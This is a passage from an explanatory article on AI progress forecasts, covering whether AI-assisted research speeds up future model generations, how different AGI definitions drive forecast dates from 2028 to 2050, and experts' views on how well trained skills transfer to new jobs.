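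Faster research also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.35 times as fast as the last. If each generation requires 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the next takes about 10.7 months and the one after that takes even less. If each requires 1.5 times as much work, the next takes about 13.3 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the research. Forecasts of runaway progress therefore depend on both how much AI helps and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

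### Dates and definitions

Forecasts of AGI vary by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting website Metaculus asks two questions with shorter lists of requirements. One is about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass for human in a text conversation, do well on language and mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The more demanding question adds harder tests of knowledge and programming, and requires the system to assemble a complicated model car.

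| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "weakly general" list | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The more demanding list | October 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Within a decade or two |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
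| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Bouchard, November 2025 | AI learns quickly from very little new data | Under 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032 |

The survey dates are medians that assume AGI arrives this century. The typical expert put the chance of that at 80%, which implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Both the survey and the Metaculus forecasts predate Astra's results.

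A short list of requirements is easier to meet by adding skills one at a time. The Metaculus rules exclude a set of specialised programs joined together, but developers could still train a single network on each item separately. That would be harder to do for every occupation, so a forecast about all occupations depends much more on transfer between tasks, or on a great deal of extra training.

Patel thinks people should expect to revise their definitions of general capability. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, so he concludes that this work requires more than he had realised. He expects models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, and thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

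Patel and Bouchard assume that skills trained in advance transfer too weakly to cover a changing job. Patel expects researchers to overcome this gradually, while Bouchard sees no sign that a solution is near and doubts that developers could collect data on every skill. For example, few recordings of psychotherapy exist because the sessions are private. Barnett and colleagues assume that transfer will improve once training is varied enough. Ng's forecast requires only the limited transfer that models already show, because he expects developers to keep doing the rest of the work by hand.
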